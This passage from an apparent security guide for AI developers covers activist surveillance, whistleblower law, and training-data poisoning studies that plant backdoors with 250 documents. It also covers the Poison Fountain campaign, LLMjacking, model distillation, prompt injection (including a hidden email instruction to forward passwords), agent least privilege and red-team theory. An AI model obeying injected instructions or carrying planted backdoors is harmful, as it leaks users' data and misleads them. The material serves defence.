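Part of the evidence was an advertisement for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to track and investigate global threats, listed as including activism, terrorism and crime. Boguslaw also found a 2025 podcast interview in which an Anthropic security manager described using Samdesk, a risk-detection service. The service had given the company about an hour's notice that organisers had brought forward a protest in a city an executive was visiting, and Anthropic's team took the executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. A colleague said the goal was "proactive and predictive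 and preventative threat engagement and management".

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment, but it responded after publication. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera* reported that the company rejected the article's headline and framing. The company denied that it was building a predictive system to surveil activists or had ever said so, and described its work as the ordinary physical security of a large company. It did not dispute the wording of the advertisement, and said activism was one of many categories of risk that its team watched to protect employees.

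The public evidence does not fully support Boguslaw's strongest claim. A manager named prediction as a goal, but nobody has produced evidence of a tool that scores activists, and in the one protest described, Anthropic moved its executive and left the demonstrators alone. Even so, the duty Boguslaw quotes lists activism alongside terrorism without limiting it to violence or break-ins. Most activism is lawful, and a company that meant only unlawful activism could easily say so.

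The security case for monitoring people who may pose a threat starts with the attacks and threats of 2026, which a company would be careless to ignore. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour through a "person-of-interest process", and that it was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. This suggests that such tracking can help a company identify some troublemakers early, but judging how well it works would also require knowing how many of the people it tracked never did anything.

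AI companies also take a risk when they don't report a threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The company had allegedly identified the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for AI companies because they face heavy liability if they stay silent and a crime follows.

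Goldman also raises the civil-liberties concern. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes him warning that as the companies "become more hated" they will feel more pressure to report people whom the police shouldn't target at all.

Two reports to the authorities show how this can go wrong. In August 2026 a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his sights. Anthropic alerted the San Francisco police but, citing internal policy, refused to show them the messages, so officers had to assess the threat without reading it. They made no arrest, and the man later told a newspaper he had been joking. In November a South Korean man told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. This time the company gave the messages to the FBI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly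 Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* reported that Korean police searched his flat on 2 December and found no explosives. He also said he had been joking, out of frustration with Claude's answers.

Both men made explicit threats, and nobody has reported that either was an activist, so the cases are not evidence that Anthropic reports people for dissent. But outsiders can't tell what its threshold for reporting someone is. Anthropic has not explained what led it to refer the Korean man's messages. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property, while the company's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergencies, the danger of death or serious injury.

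Prediction is also difficult because attackers are very rare among critics. Suppose 10,000 people post angrily about a developer and five of them will attempt violence. Software that flags 90% of the dangerous people and only 2% of the others would flag four or five attackers and about 200 harmless people, so roughly 98% of those flagged would be harmless. Attendance at protests is an even worse signal. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described hundreds of people marching past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in early 2026, and keeping a file on each of them would have given a security team almost no useful information.

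The people in such files may never learn of them, and have no way to correct them. Others may stop going to protests or signing letters for fear of ending up in one. Boguslaw fears that if the US government designates AI as critical infrastructure, officials might treat ordinary opponents as extremists. The chilling effect doesn't depend on that prediction coming true. An employee who sees activism listed with terrorism in a job advertisement may also decide not to mention a safety concern.

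A narrower rule would keep most of the security benefit. The developer can collect information about events and threats, and open a file on a person only after that person has made a threat, tried to get in or damaged something. A security team needs to know the time and place of a protest to choose another entrance, but it doesn't need the names of the people attending. Somebody outside the team should review the files, and each should expire after a set period without a new incident. When the company goes to the police, it should give them the person's exact words and the context. This rule will miss an attacker who gives no sign beforehand, but files on people's opinions would probably miss that attacker too, or bury the name among thousands of others.

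### Protection for whistleblowers

Open disagreement by staff is not a security incident. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reported that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. A whistleblower goes further by disclosing information about suspected wrongdoing, usually to someone who can act on it.

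As of July 2026, Anthropic lists three internal channels for safety concerns: one for emergencies involving harmful use of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises confidentiality so that employees can report without fear of retaliation, but it sets this policy itself and could change it.

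Whistleblower law is harder to change but narrower than many employees may assume. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not leaks to newspapers. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and that directive can protect someone who goes public, for example when the danger is imminent.

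An insider-threat programme can expose staff who report concerns anonymously. If only six people opened a test report, the access log will narrow the source of an anonymous complaint about it to those six. The developer should therefore have an outside law firm run the anonymous reporting channel, and forbid the security team from searching the logs for the source of a protected report.

### Judging by conduct

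A whistleblower, a protester and a hostile insider may hold identical views about AI, but their conduct usually distinguishes them.

| Question | Whistleblower | Protester | Hostile insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What access did the person use? | Access the job already gave | None that the public lacks | Access gained by deceit, or job access turned to theft or damage |
| What did the person take? | Evidence of a specific wrong, and little else | Nothing | Weights, keys, or far more than any complaint needs |
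| Who received it? | A manager, regulator or lawyer; sometimes a journalist | Nobody | A buyer, a rival, an attacker or the whole internet |
| Did the person use threats, force or sabotage? | No | No | Often |

Not every row in the table has to match, and the law may protect less than the rows suggest, especially when journalists are involved. Three invented cases at the example developer show how to use the table.

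A safety tester who has signed a public letter calling for a halt to AI development discovers that her company left a failed test out of its safety report. Her manager tells her to drop the matter, and she sends the four-page result to the regulator. She is a whistleblower, regardless of the letter, because she used her normal access, took only the evidence and gave it to an authority. The company should leave her access unchanged, make sure the manager doesn't punish her, and find out why the test was missing.

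Suppose an accountant protests outside one of the rented data centres on a Saturday, and on Monday invites colleagues to the next march in the staff chat. The security team has no reason to open a file on him. If the chat has a rule against advertising outside events, his manager can enforce it as for anyone else. It would be different if he opened a staff door to let marchers in, even peaceful ones, because he would be using his badge to help intruders.

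A popular engineer who has never criticised the company gives a colleague a false reason for needing the model's weights, gets the required second approval and copies part of the file to a personal drive. He then offers it to a journalist, saying that the public deserves to know how dangerous the model is. He calls himself a whistleblower, and he may be sincere. But he deceived a colleague to get access, and a test report would have proved his point without putting the weights at risk. The developer should treat him as a hostile insider by cutting off his access at once, preserving the logs and trying to recover the drive. Somebody other than his managers should also investigate his claims about the model, because they could be true.

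## Protecting training data, suppliers and the model in use

An attacker can do serious damage without copying the weights or entering the office. They can plant material in the training data or break in through a supplier's account, and anybody can send text to the finished model. Ordinary companies have long had controls for bad data, careless suppliers and stolen passwords. Most of these still help an AI developer, but each has limits because of how models learn or process text.

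### What a few hundred documents can do

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to make the model misbehave or perform worse. Earlier researchers assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The largest models train on so much text that even 0.1% of it would be far more than a few activists could write.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mostly gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. They wanted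 to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared but behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Extra clean text did not weaken the attack, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much of it as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

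A larger model therefore takes more work to defend against poisoning but no more work to poison. Suppose the example developer trains on 500 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. If its staff read 10,000 documents chosen at random, they have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The experiment included no model above 13 billion parameters, which is small today, although ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the result as applying to a model of any size. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to plant, and a more useful one may need more documents. The researchers put the poison straight into the training set, so it didn't have to get past a developer's filters. They also didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, further training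 on clean text slowly weakened it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied how poisoned text gets into a training set and what happens afterwards. Without touching any live site, it simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. It sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed a public set of filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated software could do that, though some site owners would probably notice.

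Graf and colleagues then trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up one token in a thousand, their largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Assistant training shrank the gap from 19 points to fewer than three. The effect faded more in the larger models than in the smallest, which is encouraging, although the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters.

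They also tested what happens when a developer uses a model to rewrite its training text. Rewriting removed gibberish of the sort Souly and colleagues had planted, but about two-thirds of the false claims remained. Plausible false claims may therefore be harder to remove than crude backdoors.

### Poisoning as a form of activism

Activists have begun trying this outside the laboratory. The best-documented campaign is Poison Fountain, which appeared around the start of 2026. Its developer runs a feed of text and computer code containing deliberate errors, and sympathetic website owners redirect AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to it. Futurism reported that the aim was to sabotage AI models. It also cited a source who told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If the source is right, some of the people serving bad data to crawlers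 may know how AI companies filter it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 samples from the feed in August and had people check 322 of them. The checkers found errors in 68% of those, including code with its logic reversed and a news item about a baseball team that doesn't exist. The researchers then ran the samples through filters that developers have published. The filters passed 93.6% of the poisoned code, almost the same as for real code from the internet (95.0%). They passed 0.1%, 13% or 51% of the poisoned text, depending on the filter. They rejected text mostly because it looked like technical documentation, and never because it was wrong.

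A pass rate matters only for material that a crawler has collected, and the campaign has had little success in getting its material collected so far. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the feed in the first half of 2026. The code filter is designed for public code libraries, so someone would first have to upload the bad code to one. Zhang and colleagues also searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used training collection, and found only one page made by Nepenthes, a different tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

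Nobody has yet trained a model on Poison Fountain's output and measured the result, so there is no proof that it harms models. The 250-document finding doesn't settle the question, because those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's errors are scattered over many subjects, so it would probably take far more of them to make a noticeable difference.

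The campaign also depends on very few people. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit forum. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues found in forums for debating AI involved poisoning. More often, artists altered their own pictures so that models would learn badly from them. Artists who do this to protect their own work aren't hostile activists in the sense used here, and neither are website owners who block crawlers. Poison Fountain is different because its stated purpose is sabotage.

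AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a second group, a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, that has had more visible success. It once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows that false text can reach users by a quicker route than training, since a search summary can repeat a page the system has only just retrieved. For the same reason, it isn't good evidence of poisoned training.

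### Source records, integrity checks and filters

A source record shows where each document came from and when the crawler fetched it. If a website turns out to be hostile, the developer can remove everything from it before the next training run. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so searching for known bad documents wouldn't work against it, but its web address is still a useful warning sign. Zhang and colleagues could trace the single Nepenthes page in FineWeb because its recorded time matched Common Crawl's to the second. They suggest that developers watch the forums where activists announce such tools, since Reddit users had disclosed the addresses of all three sources the researchers found in the archive. A security team can collect those addresses without keeping files on the people who post them.

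Source records work less well when the harmful text is on a reputable site. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest treating readers' comments separately from the page they appear on, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Dropping all comments would be simpler, but it would remove a lot of ordinary human conversation from the training data.

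An integrity check uses a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer computes the fingerprint when it approves a document and again just before training, to catch any edits an insider or intruder makes in between. The check also helps with collections that list only web addresses, where the content can change after the list is made. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that a person could have bought expired addresses on two such lists for about $60 and replaced 0.01% of the content. A fingerprint stored with the original list would expose the swap. The check can't detect false information that was already in a document when the crawler first fetched it.

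Most of the filters meant to catch those documents judge whether a text looks respectable. One, trained to rate educational value, gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than ordinary web text. Language models aren't yet a good substitute for human checkers either. Six of them, given the same instructions as the people who audited the feed, agreed with those people only weakly to moderately. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with a much smaller collection of 5,040 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones, where most of the detector settings found none of the poisoned examples.

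Code is easier to check than prose because a developer can run it to see whether the functions it calls exist and whether it gives the right answer, a test that is worth the computing time.

The example developer can't read 500 million web pages, so it relies on source records, a block list and a limit on how many pages its crawler takes from one site. The limit also gets the crawler out of traps like Nepenthes. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples is small enough that staff should read every one. Two people should approve any change to the set, particularly when outside contractors wrote the examples. These measures won't catch everything, so the finished model still needs repeated testing.

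### Software from other people

A typical AI system also contains hundreds of free software packages written by outsiders, and these packages depend on others that nobody at the company chose.

A software inventory lists all of these packages with their versions. When someone announces a flaw in one of them, a company can use its inventory to find every affected machine in minutes. But the inventory does not show whether a package is malicious. Many inventories also leave out downloaded models and datasets, which can contain backdoors too.

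A digital signature on a software package shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. In December 2022, the maintainers of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, warned that its test versions had been installing a counterfeit component for five days. Somebody had uploaded it to a public package library under the name of a real component, and it copied login keys and other files from users' machines. A company that accepted only packages with a known signature or fingerprint would have rejected the counterfeit.

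Signatures don't help when the genuine package has a flaw. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to different AI models and holds the keys for them. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes how an attacker that year used a flaw in a genuine LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. An inventory and a quick update help once a fix exists. Until then, the best protection is to limit what each gateway can access, for example by giving each team its own gateway with only that team's keys.

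A signature provides even less assurance for a downloaded model. It can verify which laboratory the file came from, but not whether that laboratory trained the model on poisoned data. Inspecting the file can't reliably reveal this either, so a developer that builds on someone else's model should trust it no more than it trusts the publisher.

### Contractors and the Mythos incident

Vendor review means checking a supplier's security before giving it access, and again at intervals. Reviewers usually send a questionnaire and sometimes follow it with an inspection. The supplier's answers may be mistaken or too favorable, may go out of date, and may leave out subcontractors.

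The Mythos Preview incident of April 2026 shows how much a developer's security can depend on one supplier. As described earlier, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at leading AI developers, seems to describe the same incident. According to the essay, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access given to a third-party contractor, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model only to selected organisations. The two accounts don't make clear whether everyone in the group was a contractor.

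Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability and had chosen the Glasswing members with some care, but it did not take the same care with a labelling platform that could reach the same model. A stricter questionnaire might not have revealed the flaw that the contractors exploited, but limits on the key would have made the flaw much less useful. A labelling firm's key can be restricted to one model, the firm's own network and the length of the project. If someone uses it to call any other model, the request fails and the security team gets an alert. Anthropic heard about the problem from an outsider, which suggests that no such alert reached anyone in time.

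*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers list all the models they use internally and give stronger protection to the riskier ones, including versions without safeguards and versions trained to misbehave for research. It calls for protection that can withstand state-level attackers, which is more than the example developer plans for. A smaller company can still make the list and check which contractors can access each model on it. The essay also mentions two lapses that spring that were Anthropic's own and not a supplier's. A misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos early, and the company accidentally published source code for its coding tool.

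Under RAND's SL3, suppliers should be about as secure as the developer, which a 20-person labelling firm is unlikely to manage. The example developer can usually save money by giving such a firm less to protect. Labellers need to see a model's answers, but the developer can generate these itself and send them as text, so it doesn't need to issue the firm a key.

### Stolen access keys

The digital keys that give programs access to a model sometimes end up in published code, where criminals search for them. Selling or using this stolen access has become a trade known as LLMjacking, a name researchers at the security company Sysdig coined in 2024.

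The most detailed loss figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026). Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. In one case the criminals made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, costing almost $1 million. Their keys supplied a service called Jet Night, which sold unlimited use for about $60 a month when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250.

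Menow's *Des accès à l’IA volés puis revendus* points out that these are individual cases, not averages, and there's no count of the companies that lost a few hundred dollars. Demand seems to be growing. Google found that the average price of an AI account on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

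The usual controls for passwords also work well for keys. A company can keep keys out of its code, limit what each key can do, replace keys regularly and watch for unusual use. After a theft, it has to cancel the stolen key with the provider, because that key will keep working even if the company switches its own programs to a new one.

Attackers have already got past some of these controls. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reported that another group got round per-account usage limits by constantly creating and deleting temporary accounts. In several cases the victim's AI services were off until the thieves switched them on, so even a company that doesn't use a cloud provider's AI models should get an alert when somebody enables them.

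A limit on total spending is harder to avoid. Losses in the Jet Night case ran at about $2,000 a minute, so a company-wide cap of $5,000 a day would have stopped the requests after about two and a half minutes. The cap has to cut off service, because an email warning sent at 3 a.m. may go unread until the money is gone. However, a thief or an activist could use up the allowance on purpose and leave the company without its model for the rest of the day. Setting a separate cap for each product keeps such an outage small. The key used to spend the money shouldn't also allow its holder to raise the cap.

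The example developer uses keys and also issues them to customers. Someone who steals a customer's key can use the model under that customer's name, and the customer will probably dispute the bill. Closing suspicious accounts works poorly against this kind of theft, because the account belongs to a real business with a good record.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can learn from a model without a stolen key by opening an account, asking a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. The copy doesn't contain the original weights and is usually worse than the original, but it can cheaply gain abilities that were expensive to develop. It may also lack the original's safeguards.

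ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that Google had tracked more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce the reasoning abilities of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Google said its systems countered them automatically, but it didn't show how many similar attempts went unnoticed, which would be hard for any company to know.

Access control fails here because the copier has authorised access, as iAfrica notes in its account of Google's findings. The cap on outbound traffic doesn't help much either. A set of 100,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, would come to about 400 megabytes. The example developer's 16-megabit connection for customers could carry that in under four minutes, and if it were spread over a month, nobody would notice it in the traffic figures. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost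 the copier $1,000.

The developer can make copying slower and more expensive. It can verify who its large customers are, limit how fast new accounts may grow, and look for groups of accounts whose questions cover a subject too systematically for normal use. Hiding the model's intermediate reasoning deprives copiers of some of the most useful training material. A contract that forbids distillation may deter a competitor with assets to lose. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers, some of whom ask thousands of systematic questions for good reasons, such as testing the model before they buy.

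Crime syndicates and activists have less use for this method, so it belongs mainly in the competitor's row of the threat profile. A developer that can't tolerate any copying would have to stop selling access to the model's answers.

### Why prompt injection has no patch

Attackers can also use prompt injection to do harm through the text a model takes in. In an experiment described by ExecutiveGov, researchers hid instructions in outside content and got ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account. In another, they took over a smart-home system.

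Programmers solved a similar problem in databases years ago. Attackers used to type database commands into the boxes on web forms, and badly written websites would carry them out. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This change permanently stops the attack on that form.

The same repair isn't possible for a language model, because it reads its instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which part comes from whom and train the model to give less authority to documents, which reduces the number of successful attacks. But this training only makes the model less likely to follow a document's instructions, whereas the database follows a fixed rule. If a developer trains the model to resist one wording, an attacker can try another wording, another language,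 or a story in which following the instruction seems reasonable.

Filters that look for suspicious text have the same weakness. Suppose a filter and a well-trained model together stop 99% of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who sends 100 different messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. Stopping 99% is a good result for spam, because one unwanted advertisement does little harm, but one malicious instruction could do much more harm if it reaches an agent with access to the company's files.

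A defender should therefore assume that an injection will eventually work, and limit what it can reach. This makes least privilege the main defence. An ordinary program outside the model enforces the limits, so they hold however clever the injection's wording is. For example, if the agent's login doesn't have permission to open a file, an injected message can't make the agent open it with that login.

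### Limits on an agent's access

Companies often ignore this advice. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than they needed and only 22% applied access rules consistently. It also cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. The IBM figure is less informative than it looks, because organisations without incidents may lack those controls nearly as often.

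Giving an agent too much access is understandable, because an agent with wide access can do more work and the person setting it up doesn't know in advance which files it will need. The quickest solution is to let it use an employee's own account. Choi's economic model assumes that the damage from a break-in grows with such access unless the company has good controls.

To keep its access narrow, an agent should have its own account, so that its rights and log entries aren't mixed up with a person's. The account should have only the rights that the current task needs, and lose them when the task ends. A person should approve any action that can't be undone, such as paying money or deleting records. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents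 most data thefts by prompt injection, so the developer can remove whichever the task needs least.

Least privilege also has limits. Some agents need access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages, such as an assistant that answers a manager's mail using the manager's files. Permissions also control which actions an agent may take but not its reasons for taking them, so an agent allowed to issue refunds can issue one to a thief. And if two agents with narrow permissions can message each other, an injection in the first may use the second's access, so the developer has to consider their combined permissions.

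### An agent that reads outside email

The example developer receives 500 emails a day at its public support address and wants an agent to answer them. Anyone can write to the address, so the agent will read text from strangers. The company considers two setups. In the first, the agent works through the support manager's account. In the second, the agent has its own account, and an ordinary program handles everything that doesn't require reading.

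| What a successful injection could reach | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The manager's mailbox, with 40,000 messages | The one message the agent is reading |
| Customer records | All 2,000 customers | The sender's own record, which the program supplies after the sender logs in |
| Internal files and staff chat | Everything the manager can open | Nothing |
| Outgoing messages | Any text to any address, immediately | A draft to the original sender, which an employee has to approve |
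| Websites | Any | None |
| Access keys | Any key the manager can read or create | None |

Suppose an attacker sends a billing complaint with a hidden instruction to find messages containing passwords and forward them, and that the instruction works equally well on the model under both designs.

With broad access, the agent searches the mailbox and sends what it finds. The attacker may then have a customer's password, an access key that somebody emailed to the manager, or a link for resetting a login. The agent can also create a new key, and the company may soon have a bill like the ones Google described. In the log, all of this looks like the manager's own activity. Even so, the attacker shouldn't be able to reach the weights, because at SL3 a support manager has no access to them.

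With narrow access, the agent tries to follow the same instruction but has no mailbox to search. At most, it can write the attacker a draft containing what the attacker sent and perhaps the attacker's own customer record. The draft could still deceive the employee who reads it, for example with a convincing note asking them to reset an account, so the company should tell staff to treat the agent's drafts as if the email's sender had written them. Drafts should also appear as plain text, because a hidden image could send information out when it loads. The agent should keep nothing from earlier messages, or one malicious email could affect how it handles the next.

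If the company receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 1% of them work, about ten injections will succeed under either design. With broad access, each could expose 40,000 messages and 2,000 customers. With narrow access, the company would get ten bad drafts and would depend on its employees to notice them.

The narrow design takes more staff time. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each of 500 drafts will need more than four hours a day, and by the third hour may be approving them without reading. The company can reduce this work by writing a set of standard replies and letting the agent pick one by number. An injection could then only make the agent pick the wrong reply, which is harmless enough that these replies can go out without approval. If standard replies suit four in five emails, the employee has 100 drafts left to check, which takes 50 minutes.

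Someone will eventually ask for the agent to search old emails too, because customers refer to earlier conversations. The program could supply the sender's past messages, as it does the sender's record, without giving the agent access to the rest of the mailbox.

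## Testing the defences and handling a break-in

The example developer now has rules for its weights, staff, suppliers and support agent. It also needs to test whether those rules work and to know what to do if a thief gets through anyway.

### From a written policy to a real attack

A written policy that two people must approve any copy of the model's weights, for example, shows that managers have decided on the rule, but not that anyone follows it.

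In an internal review, the company's own staff inspect the system. They might find that the approval software is running at one data centre and switched off at the other. RAND expects such a review at least once a year, even at SL1. An internal review is cheap because the reviewers already know where to look. But they often share the assumptions of whoever built the system, and a junior engineer may not want to report a director's shortcut.

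An outside auditor is under less of that pressure. If the auditor picks 40 of last year's copy requests and finds two approvals on each, that is decent evidence that people follow the rule when they use the approval software. This check would miss any copies made without the software, because those leave no request.

A red team can show that the defences fail by copying the weights without approval. If it doesn't manage to, the company learns only that these particular people couldn't do it in the time they had. A report of no findings from a weak red team will reassure the board, but it is therefore little evidence that the defences work.

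### What RAND asks of a red team

At SL2, RAND wants an accredited outside organisation to review and attack the system before the company treats it as secure. At SL3, the company's own security team also attacks the system continuously, and testers try to get into the buildings. On top of this, RAND asks for an outside red team with:

- the skill to imitate the attackers the company is planning for, usually from people with a record of finding and exploiting real flaws
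- enough money for complicated attacks
- the system's design and code
- employee logins, so that it can play the insider
- any other access it asks for, if that lets it test another part of the system

RAND doesn't say how much money is enough for testing. An OC3 attacker may spend several months and $1 million, and few companies will pay ten testers for that long. Giving the testers the system's design and some logins makes up part of the difference, because they don't have to spend months finding out what a patient attacker would eventually learn.

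RAND wants the team to pay special attention to the interface to the weights and the login system that protects it. The team should also test each of SL3's two security layers separately, and the company should count a failure of either as a failure of the whole, even when the other layer would have stopped the thief. Otherwise, a useless layer can go unnoticed for years because the other one works.

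The example developer can put a 1-terabyte dummy file beside the real weights and ask the testing team to steal the dummy, so that a successful test doesn't leave a copy of the model on a contractor's computer. Only two managers should know the test dates, so the exercise also tests the people who watch the alerts.

### Noticing an intruder

The developer needs two methods for finding people who have got past the first defences, in addition to the logs and anomaly alerts that already protect the weights.

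A decoy file, or honeypot, is bait for intruders. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens it. Most employees shouldn't know which files are decoys. Many experts told RAND that decoys don't work, and a careful thief may well avoid them. But they are cheap and cause few false alarms, because nobody has an honest reason to open one.

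The other method is to search regularly for intruders who are already inside, which security teams call a compromise assessment. Investigators assume that somebody has broken in and look for accounts nobody remembers creating, programs that restart themselves and connections nobody can explain.

All these methods produce the same silence when they are broken as when there is no intruder. The company has to test them deliberately.

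| Method | Signs that it is failing | A quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Gaps in time; machines that send no records; several people using one login | Ask who opened a certain file last Tuesday, and time the answer |
| Anomaly alerts | Staff close most alerts unread; serious ones wait until Monday | Send a large, harmless file out at night |
| Decoy files | Staff know which files are fake; backup software keeps setting off the alert | Have a tester open one |
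| Searches for intruders | They cover the same machines every time and never find anything | Hide a harmless unknown program beforehand |

### How many rounds of testing are enough?

A red team finds some flaws, the company repairs them, and the next team finds others. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out when this process would leave no flaws to find. Vassilev had already proved that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every attack, but Majumdar and Chavan let the defender keep changing the guardrails.

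Suppose there are N possible attacks and the company tests in rounds. The theorem has three conditions:

- In each round, the testers have at least a chance e of finding any given attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- Engineers repair everything the testers find before the next round.
- Repairs last.

Any one attack then survives a round with probability at most 1 − e, and survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most N(1 − e)ᵗ. To get this below a small number d, it is enough to run

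t = ln(N/d) / e

rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − d, the company has by then covered every attack.

If there are 10,000 possible attacks, each round has a 1% chance of finding any given one, and the company accepts a 5% risk of missing something, then N/d is 200,000. Its natural logarithm is about 12.21, and dividing that by 0.01 gives 1,221 rounds. These would take more than 23 years at one round a week but about 51 days at one an hour, so the company needs automated tests between visits from the human red team.

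The number of attacks, N, matters less than e, the chance of finding each one. Doubling N adds only about 70 rounds, while halving e doubles the total. But e has to hold even for the attack that is hardest to find, so if there is an attack no tester would try, e is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. That is a good reason to combine automated tests with people who think differently from the programmers who wrote those tests.

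Repairing causes instead of single attacks also saves time. Suppose each round tries one of the 10,000 attacks at random. Repairing them one by one would take about 98,000 rounds on average. If each repair stopped a whole family of 100 related attacks, the average would fall to about 520.

The guarantee fails when the attack surface keeps growing. Every new tool, longer input limit or product adds attacks. Suppose ten new attacks appear each round and testers have a 1% chance of finding each open one. The number of open attacks settles at about 1,000, because at that point testers find ten a round, and more rounds don't bring it down. Majumdar and Chavan show that testers can still eventually cover each particular attack on a growing surface, but there is always another one open that a thief could use.

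It also fails when repairs don't last. Training a model further can undo its earlier safety training, and an ordinary software update can reintroduce an old vulnerability. If one repair in a thousand failed each round, about 900 of the 10,000 attacks would work at any given time.

The company should therefore save every attack it has patched against and rerun them all before each update. Majumdar and Chavan add harmless requests that the system must still accept, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass. Because a language model's answers vary, an attack has to fail about 300 times in a row before the company can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time.

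Real break-ins also reveal flaws, and repairing them prevents a repeat. But if attackers steal a model's weights in the first break-in, the repair comes too late for that model. Majumdar and Chavan also model when testing and repair would deter an attacker altogether, but their guarantee does not cover this first loss.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, had a serious break-in that involved no criminals or activists. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with some of their safeguards reduced.

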